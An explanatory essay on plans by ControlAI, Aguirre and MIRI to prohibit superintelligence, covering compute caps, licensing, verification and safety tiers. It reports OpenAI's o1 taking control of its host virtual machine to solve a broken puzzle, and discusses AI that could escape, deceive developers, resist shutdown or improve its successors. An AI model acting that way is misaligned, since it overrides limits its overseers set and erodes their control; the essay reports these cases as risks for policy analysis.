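# Phased plans to prohibit superintelligence and the research they depend on

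## What the plans would prohibit, and the technical facts behind them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several advocacy organizations want governments to prohibit its development, at least until researchers can show that people would stay in control of it, and have published detailed plans for doing so. The main ones are *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the London group ControlAI; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute; and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. All three plans are based on the view that nobody currently knows how to control such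 a system, and that building one anyway could end in human extinction.

### Which systems the plans single out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is somewhere beyond that level. The press uses the word loosely. For example, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) describes it as AI that "outperforms the best human minds". Each plan sets its own legal threshold.

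Aguirre considers "human level" a poor yardstick because people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI can be far better than all of them at arithmetic while lagging at something else. Aguirre breaks AGI into autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and may be very competent but relies on its user to act. Full AGI in Aguirre's sense would have all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a large number of AGIs, each more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

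The combination is a concern partly because it makes a system's behavior hard to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it can only play chess. General systems don't have that limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it developed many abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted. If such a system can also act on its own, it can take unexpected actions in the world as well as produce unexpected text. A sufficiently general system could also do AI research, so it might help build a stronger successor, which would then build a stronger one still. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research.

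The plans would still allow other kinds of AI. The MIRI draft explicitly exempts uses such as self-driving cars and would let today's models stay in service. Aguirre wants more of what the essay calls "Tool AI", systems that may be very powerful but either lack at least one of the three properties or come with firm guarantees of control.

### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is in practice a list of billions or trillions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts with more or less random weights, feeds in data, computes a score for how wrong the output was (the "loss"), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained model works, but no one can identify a goal or a rule by reading the weights, or add one by editing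 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, describes two stages in developing an AI model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text (and often images and sound) from a large part of the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers automatically, so developers can use this method at scale without human graders.

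Inference means running a finished model. For a long time it took little computation per query. Reasoning models use more because they generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when given more computation. Developers also wrap models in software that gives them memory, a web browser and other tools, creating "agents" that can carry out a task over many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A ban that restricts only the size of the initial training run would not directly limit these newer sources of improvement.

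The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a running model is a rate, in FLOP per second. The two have similar abbreviations and are often confused. Aguirre put the training compute of leading models in early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, where 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, a training run of that size would take roughly a billion years.

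For pre-training there is a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to pass a token through the network (one multiplication and one addition), plus about four more to work out how each weight should change. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

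6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to the figures for real models from 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model may generate many attempts at each problem before learning from them, so a regulator would have to add that computation separately.

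Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so the same model uses about 140 billion FLOP per token. At seven tokens per second, which Aguirre considers enough to keep up with human thought, this comes to roughly 10¹² FLOP per second. Aguirre's figure for GPT-4-class models is much higher, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. It is based on 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4, which by the rule above would require 280 trillion parameters, but the essay elsewhere puts the largest models at "trillions". The per-token figure is probably too high by a factor of about a thousand. Chips sit partly idle while they generate text, so the hardware must be rated for more FLOP per second than the model uses, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. An error of this kind matters little for a limit on training but more for a speed limit defined relative to human speed.

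The plans also define a FLOP differently. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Aguirre counts operations on 16-bit numbers and notes that a chip's performance can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on the precision. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to specify in detail how to count operations before any limit depends on the count.

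### Why computing power is the favoured handle

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early and influential paper on the subject, lists four properties that make compute suitable for regulation. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny people access to it, which they cannot do with an idea. They can also measure it. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a handful of companies, so a rule that binds them reaches nearly everyone.

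Governments had begun to regulate AI through computing power before any of the plans appeared. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level no publicly known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

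Hardware in AI chips might also enforce the rules. Phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved operating systems, and Aguirre extends the idea to AI chips in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to run only a fixed amount of computation before it needs a new permit, so withholding the permit would switch the model off. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, because they regard remote checking as immature and expect owners to get around it wherever inspectors don't know where the chips are. Their draft therefore begins with finding the chips and giving inspectors physical access. It would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and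 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025).

Limiting compute has a weakness, which Aguirre concedes: compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. The relationship between compute and capability changes with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computation yields. The research group Epoch AI explains, in describing its capabilities index, that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If new methods halve the computation a given ability requires, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ before, without anyone breaking a rule. Miotti's draft treaty therefore has its parties meet every year to revise the limits, and Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces the better methods. Restricting research is far more intrusive, and they say it is normally a bad idea.

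### Thresholds, caps, licences and verification

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which some duty begins, such as reporting a training run. A compute cap is an amount that no one may exceed. A licence is permission that a developer must get in advance, usually by convincing a regulator that the system will be safe. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records critics' fears that licensing would shut out smaller competitors and let large companies capture the regulator. A moratorium is a halt that lasts until some date or until some condition is met. Verification means the ways one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it, from counting chips to interviewing researchers.

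The numbers in circulation span six orders of magnitude:

| Training compute | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation begins in Miotti's draft treaty |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Both drafts prohibit anything larger |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The 70-billion-parameter example |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Reporting begins in Keep the Future Human |
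| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting began under Executive Order 14110 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Starting level of the cap in Keep the Future Human |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's plan, in large part because their aims differ. Aguirre intends his cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and leaves AGI mainly to liability law and licensing. Scher and colleagues want to stop general capabilities from advancing at all, and they set their limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

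### From a six-month pause to a phased prohibition

The plans descend from an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. Semafor noted two years later that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call. The letter had no mechanism to enforce the pause. It specified no amount of computation and no inspectors, and it left open what would happen after the six months.

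Miotti's draft treaty of November 2023 provided for numerical limits, yearly reviews and negotiations towards an international agency that could lift the moratorium if there was "compelling evidence" of safety. ControlAI, which Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Aguirre's essay came out in March 2025. MIRI's draft followed that November, shortly after a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

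The newer plans add a sequence, most plainly in *A Narrow Path*. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 creates international institutions so that the ban survives rivalry between states. Scientists wait until Phase 2 to build the foundations for powerful AI under human control. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign guide for citizens and organizations, also starts with national measures and adds a treaty once enough countries have acted. In an example from an appendix to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the US government asks companies to stop any run above the cap, opens talks with other countries, and sets up oversight and licensing within about a year. The American pause may end if the other countries refuse to follow.

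MIRI's draft puts less weight on one country pausing first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so their staged version begins with transparency and confidence-building between states. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

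Each phase depends on a different kind of research. A national cap requires an agreed way to count FLOP, which is mostly a matter of careful accounting. A treaty requires verification that rivals would trust. Ending the ban requires a science of alignment that does not yet exist. No one knows when that science will be complete, so MIRI's authors say a halt could last decades.

AI development has moved closer to what these plans were meant to prevent. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors. It proposed that laboratories publish, among other things, how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October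 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's analysis as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both said they were quite uncertain about how to interpret it.

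These models took less computation to train than many people had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes post-training, according to a forum note by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Because Kaplan said only "most", the very strongest models may have used more. Aguirre's cap is ten times Kaplan's figure, so it would have permitted all the models that figure covers. MIRI's cap would very likely have ruled out the frontier ones, but Scher and colleagues designed it for a time when no system could yet do much of the work of AI research. Once such a system exists, they warned, limits on training are not enough, and governments must also control how people run it.

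## A Narrow Path: a twenty-year ban, then international institutions, then controlled development

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport explained on a forum that they wrote it because they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. Later that month, Miotti went through it phase by phase with Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

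Miotti calls the twenty years a "forcing function" because it makes the authors ask whether, with every measure in force, they would really expect nobody to build superintelligence for that long. Without a ban, Miotti expected it in three to fifteen years. The low end came from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the high end allows for bigger models no longer bringing progress, which would then have to come from better algorithms. Twenty years is also a guess at how long governments need to set up institutions and scientists need to lay foundations, with some allowance for delays. This reasoning doesn't show that the ban would be safe to lift after twenty years. Miotti agreed with Docker's suggestion that in principle the ban should last as long as the problems do, and that the number mainly gives people something to rally around.

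### Phase 0: four conditions

The first condition is that no AI improves other AI. Miotti considers this necessary because a system that can improve itself or its successor can undo any other limit, and because people couldn't keep up with changes at machine speed. To exclude ordinary software, "A Narrow Path" coined the term "found systems" for programs produced by mathematical optimization, such as a neural network's weights, rather than written by a person. Found systems may not improve found systems, but people may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimize other handwritten code. Miotti's clear example of a violation was GPT-4 helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers is allowed, and so is Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. An OpenAI engineer who has a chatbot write some training code falls in between, and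 Miotti would leave such cases to company protocols and the courts.

The second condition rules out AI that can escape the environment its developers put it in. Miotti had expected such behavior fairly soon, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported something like it in the documentation for its model o1. Testers had given o1 a broken computer-security puzzle that couldn't be solved the intended way. The model gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server, so people disagree about whether this counts as an escape. Miotti wants outside inspectors to settle such questions. A company that finds this ability in one of its models would have to remove or contain the ability, or give up the model if that isn't possible.

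The third condition, "no unbounded AIs", requires developers to be able to say in advance what their AI will and won't be able to do, just as engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. Some AI already meets this condition, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein structures and outputs nothing else. Docker took the condition to mean that only narrow systems are safe. Miotti disagreed, saying that a general system could pass if its developer demonstrated that it lacks every ability the law treats as dangerous, such as helping someone make biological weapons. One way would be to train it on no chemistry data, provided that it hadn't learned chemistry from the rest of its training data. Miotti did not explain how a developer would establish that it hadn't, which seems to be most of the difficulty.

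The fourth condition limits general intelligence. Nobody can measure that directly, so *A Narrow Path* uses training compute as the main stand-in. As Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the paper also considered counting a model's parameters, but preferred compute because regulators can monitor it more easily. As a backstop, governments would test AI systems against remote workers, people who do their whole job through a computer. A system that outperformed them would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it used in training. The test is meant to catch a breakthrough in algorithms that makes a small model generally capable.

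### The licensing system

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. They list the plan's thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second of hardware speed, where regulation begins, and 10²⁷ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which nobody may exceed. The ceiling on training is the same as Aguirre's cap. Regulation begins at a level ten thousand times higher than in Miotti's own draft treaty of 2023. Between the two levels, a developer needs permission:

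1. Companies that run large amounts of computing hardware register where their chips are, report how customers use them, check who those customers are, and keep a means of shutting a model down.
2. A developer planning a large training run applies to the national regulator, which has to approve the run before it starts.
3. Before release, the developer shows what the model can and cannot do. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a regulator with doubts can refuse.
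4. The comparison with remote workers can bring in models that took too little computation to need a licence. Miotti left open which threshold such a model would count as having crossed, and therefore whether it would need a licence or be illegal.

The regulators would be independent of politicians. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently or prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. One forum reader worried that owners might hesitate to shut down a model because doing so would cost them money. The reader would rather give the off switch to the regulator and let companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. ControlAI's later proposals to the British government keep the basic scheme and would license developers above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks".

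Like Aguirre's cap, the compute ceiling would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. But the comparison with remote workers or the rule against AI that improves AI might have stopped them.

### Is the ban on AI improving AI worth its cost?

That rule drew the sharpest objection in the forum discussion of the *A Narrow Path* summary. A commenter argued that it did not belong in the plan because it covers few dangers that the other three conditions miss, or covers them ineffectively. The commenter thought a strong version would be too unpopular to pass and a weak one would be useless, and wanted a less demanding plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appear.

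The authors asked whether the rule still seemed too onerous given the definition of found systems, which they said applies to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software alone. The commenter answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights that came from optimization, so the definition covers them all. That seems right as far as the rule's burden is concerned. The burden comes from AI companies losing the use of their own models for writing code and running experiments, not from limits on ordinary software. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding up their engineers this way. They rely on it far more now, so the rule would be harder to pass than it was then.

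A Narrow Path has the better case on whether the rule adds safety. AI that does research could speed up the gains in algorithmic efficiency that weaken any compute limit, and the comparison with remote workers would catch the resulting model only after someone had built it. Another forum reader considered algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, because regulators can't easily block it by monitoring large data centres. But the same difficulty makes the ban itself hard to enforce. Inspectors who count chips wouldn't detect an engineer asking a chatbot for help with a training script, because that leaves no trace outside the company.

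The ban would also matter less if AI systems turned out to be reluctant to improve themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of self-improvement would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do, and that self-improvement is therefore less likely than most accounts assume. This argument concerns what an AI would choose, so it is less reassuring if a company orders its models to work on the next one and they obey. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would allow AI research to be automated at a deliberate pace and proposes 23 preparatory measures. It thinks that even automation at this pace might improve AI much faster than today, which ControlAI's rule is meant to prevent.

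### Phase 1: a commission and a shared laboratory

National bans might not last. Miotti expects a country that has restricted its own companies to lose patience if others race ahead. Phase 1 therefore begins with non-proliferation, the idea from nuclear arms control that a dangerous technology is easier to govern when fewer countries and companies have it. This would rule out publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models. Miotti argues that non-proliferation also protects privacy, because once dangerous AI is in every house, only very intrusive surveillance could keep it under control.

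Miotti described two international bodies on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The International AI Safety Commission would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would monitor stocks of computing power, check that each country enforces the safety conditions and runs its own licensing system, and let countries check on each other. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory with the security of a national-security programme. It could do more advanced research than private companies may, and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, proposed an earlier version of the laboratory, called MAGIC. Only MAGIC could develop AI above a danger threshold, while work below it would go on as usual.

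GUARD is also the main incentive to join. Docker asked why Nigeria, say, should sign if its economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that superintelligence threatens Nigeria too, that members would receive GUARD's technology, and that countries breaking the rules would face sanctions. Docker then pointed out that much of what GUARD discovers could also serve as a weapon, and asked whether Nigeria would actually get it. Miotti conceded the difficulty. A system that designs medicines might also design pathogens, so GUARD might release some results only through restricted channels, for example to member governments. That would make the offer less attractive to the countries it is meant to win over. Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a critique written at a weekend policy event that ControlAI supported, likewise concluded that states need stronger incentives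 to sign. Miotti's last argument was that if countries don't cooperate, one will eventually have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war.

To make cheating slow, the authors limit the size of each data centre as well as each training run. Miotti compares this with the "breakout time" in nuclear inspections, the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break the rules. At the two ceilings listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, the calculation is:

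10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

Chips run below their rated speed during training, so the actual time would be longer, about eight years if they averaged 40% of that speed. But ten such data centres working together at full speed would need only four months. Docker raised this possibility, and Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make such training inefficient and that monitoring and sanctions would have to deal with the rest. The limit also doesn't prevent the training of smaller models, since a single legal data centre at full speed could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

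An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the ceiling amounts to about 10,000 of them. Miotti called the limit "pretty high", though Docker's example of a million-chip data centre would exceed it around a hundredfold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is near the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. Regulation starts at a hundredth of that size, so regulators would depend heavily on owners to declare their hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists inspectors, satellites, monitoring of electricity use and a register of chip locations among the plan's measures, but not tracking chips as they leave the factory.

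Inspectors can visit data centres now, so Miotti does not want governments to wait for better technology. The "gold standard" would be chips that report whether a training run has a valid licence and how much computation it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed several other international proposals and found that they all depend on mechanisms of this kind that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

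### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

Phase 2 aims for "transformative AI" that people control as a tool and that can automate whatever physical and mental work a society chooses. It still excludes superintelligence. To reach transformative AI, *A Narrow Path* calls for researchers to build a science of intelligence and an accompanying metrology, or science of measurement.

Miotti compares measuring AI's capabilities to measuring temperature. People once judged temperature only by touch, and experiments gradually led to scales and then a theory. AI research has scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it. They predict that ten times more computation will give a better model, but not at what point it will program as well as a given professional or start to persuade people. With a real measure, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes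 able to overpower people and keep it well below that level, as engineers do with the load on a bridge.

The work would begin with what Miotti calls "grounded" benchmarks, and theory would be developed from their results. Miotti would give AI systems and people the same real tasks to find out, for instance, whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Many existing tests show only that one model scores two points above another, and developers often train models specifically to do well on them.

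The other half of Phase 2 is safe-by-design engineering. Developers would write a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a system may and may not do, and then prove that the system meets it. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, at considerable expense. Miotti would start with partial proofs, for example that a model with a fixed amount of computation and no internet connection can't do serious damage. AI could help with the proofs, and Miotti pointed to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements. None of this shows that anyone can specify or prove much about the behavior of a large neural network, which is a far harder case than handwritten helicopter software because nobody wrote down the network's rules.

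Docker doubted that the theory could come first. Tinkerers built working steam engines, some of which failed, and the science came later. Miotti accepted this history but thought AI development can't follow the same path, because people can learn from a factory explosion but not from an accident that kills everyone. Some nuclear tests produced far larger explosions than expected, even though their designers had a theory.

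### The research each phase assumes

| Phase and measure | What researchers must be able to do | When the plan expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI improving AI | Tell how much a model contributed to its successor | Phase 0 |
| 0: no escape | Detect the ability before the model uses it | Phase 0 |
| 0: no unbounded AI | Predict a general model's abilities before release | Phase 2 |
| 0: limit on general intelligence | Count computation consistently; compare AI with workers | Starts in Phase 0, matures in Phase 2 |
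| 1: the commission | Verify computing power in ways that rivals trust | Inspections at once, special chips later |
| 1: GUARD | Prove that advanced systems are safe to share | Phase 2 |
| 2: controlled transformative AI | Explain intelligence; specify and prove safe behavior | Phase 2 |

The third row is the most awkward. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* says that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be, yet Phase 0 requires developers to do something close to that before they release one. Testing doesn't solve this problem. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Giftson T found that the plan's rules on capabilities "lack technical soundness", and judged that even a revised version would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

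GUARD has a similar problem, because from Phase 1 onwards it would work closer to superintelligence than anyone else without the measurements that could show how close it had come. Miotti presents it partly as a way to keep countries from developing superintelligence by accident, but the same accident could still happen in a shared laboratory. A Narrow Path could avoid this by keeping GUARD's systems below a fixed limit until Phase 2 is well advanced, though GUARD would then have less to offer new members.

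In Phase 0 the burden of proof is on developers, so the regulator refuses permission for any general model they cannot show is bounded, and the ban holds without any new science. But this would prohibit much more than superintelligence. Today's general chatbots would probably fail, since their developers keep discovering abilities after release, as Miotti complains. Miotti also told Docker that even under the ban, AI would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates. Narrow systems might do some of this work, but a general model good enough to replace remote workers would exceed the plan's own limit. How much AI remains legal in Phase 0 therefore depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. Miotti asked only for "a very confident estimate" in the case of AlphaFold, which is much easier to predict than a chatbot.

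## Keep the Future Human: limits on computing power, liability and safety tiers

In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre endorses ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* but expects it to take even more political will than his own plan. ControlAI would prohibit whole categories of AI and put the most advanced research in one international laboratory. Aguirre would leave that research with companies and increase their legal duties as their systems become more dangerous. His main outright prohibition is on exceeding a fixed amount of computation. In another footnote, he suggests forbidding AI that can replicate or improve itself, or that developers design to escape or deceive. That suggestion is close to ControlAI's Phase 0 conditions, but none of Aguirre's four measures deals with it directly.

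### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's division of AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence also decides which rules apply to a system, because he expects the most acute dangers where all three are strong. Aguirre argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that software with all three could replace a person outright. To turn the idea into law, someone has to decide when a property counts as strong. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* contain these tests:

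- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range, handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold doesn't.
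- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general model means a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

AlphaFold is clearly Tool AI, because it is expert but neither general nor autonomous. A system that could do a biologist's whole job, from choosing the questions to running the experiments, and could do the same in any other field, would not be Tool AI. Aguirre argues, for example, that since the world already has nuclear physicists, it is better to give them tools than to build an artificial one.

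Tool AI includes much more than narrow programs. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also accepts general "oracles" that answer hard questions but can't act, and general systems at human level but not above it. Developers could combine several AI components with ordinary software into a system that people can monitor. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. A regulator might struggle to tell such a system from an agent, which is also a model wrapped in ordinary software. The distinction would have to depend on how many of the important decisions people still make.

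When a tool does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. He means a probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such numbers, for example the mean time between failures.

Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He still thinks waiting is better, because a catastrophe might be permanent, while almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, though this is less true for people who are already ill. Tool AI would probably also displace many workers over a period of years. Governments would have to restrict the publication of powerful models, since users can remove the safety measures. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear...maybe". He is more confident only about tools about as powerful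 as the best systems of early 2025.

Some researchers outside the campaign also assume that AI can develop in a direction other than replacing people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue on technical and economic grounds that too much AI research goes into automating labour and too little into helping people work. They attribute this partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If they are right about the incentives, companies won't switch to Tool AI on their own, and something like Aguirre's liability rules would have to give them a financial reason to do so.

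### The four measures

**Compute oversight.** Under Keep the Future Human, developers would report the computation used to train and run any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they would submit well-documented estimates every quarter. Later they would attach a cryptographically certified total to every output. Aguirre, who wrote the plan, equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200 figure holds only for operations on 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the precision Aguirre uses elsewhere, it would take more than 400 B200s. This discrepancy shows the need for the counting standard that the plan calls for.

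**Compute caps.** The caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The running limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, and hardware of that speed would reach the training cap in about four months:

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Aguirre wants numerical limits because an international prohibition has to be unambiguous and easy to verify, and operations are easier to count than capability is to measure. The training cap keeps systems from becoming too powerful, and the running cap keeps them from operating too quickly. He chose 10²⁷ operations for the training cap because it was more than anyone had used to train a model by early 2025. He does not calculate that systems below it are safe, and would raise or lower the number as researchers learn how capability grows with computation. He also says that only a very low cap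 would be likely to stop a disruptive AGI, so the plan relies on liability and safety tiers to do that.

**Enhanced liability.** Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be liable for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody could show the developers were at fault, unless they showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive, reliably controllable or small. Aguirre wants liability early because legislators can clarify it before detailed safety standards exist. Regulation can be slow, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force.

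The exemption for small systems may be too generous. Keep the Future Human would set its threshold at least ten times below the caps, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP of training. By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that, so some might avoid strict liability on size alone. Aguirre's method of counting would put a few more of them above the threshold, because it includes the computation used to produce any AI-generated training data.

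Under the tiered safety and security standards, a regulator would count how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. The developer's main evidence would be a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
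| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees this limit on risk, plus requirements such as controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
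| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

By these rules, GPT-4 and AlphaFold are both in RT-1, and o3 is in RT-2. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, is also in RT-2 because Aguirre lists it as both general and expert. That tier seems too high for a program that plays games, since a company would need an audited safety case to release it. Counting properties can also put a system in too low a tier. Aguirre notes that an AI with expertise in virology should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

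RT-3 raises a bigger problem because it would probably cover many of the agents that companies sell in 2026. An agent is strong in all three properties if it is built on a model at least as capable as o3 and can work through long tasks alone. Developers of these agents would owe guarantees that nobody yet knows how to give. Aguirre may be content with that, since he expects most companies to respond by not building AGI. But he designed the measure to steer future development, and it would now take existing products off the market.

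The tiers also let a company start training an AGI with only an approved plan, and don't require it to guarantee the system's safety until release. Elsewhere, Keep the Future Human says the top licences should require guarantees "before development", and warns that it is dangerous to build a system and then decide whether it is deeply unsafe. The stricter requirement fits the paper's argument better, because a system that can escape or deceive its developers could do so before release.

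The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before Aguirre's essay, has nearly the same tiers but a tougher rule for release. A company could release an AGI only after proving mathematically that people can control it and that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre's essay replaces the proof with a safety case, which is easier to provide and leaves the regulator to judge how good the evidence is.

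### From an American pause to an international agency

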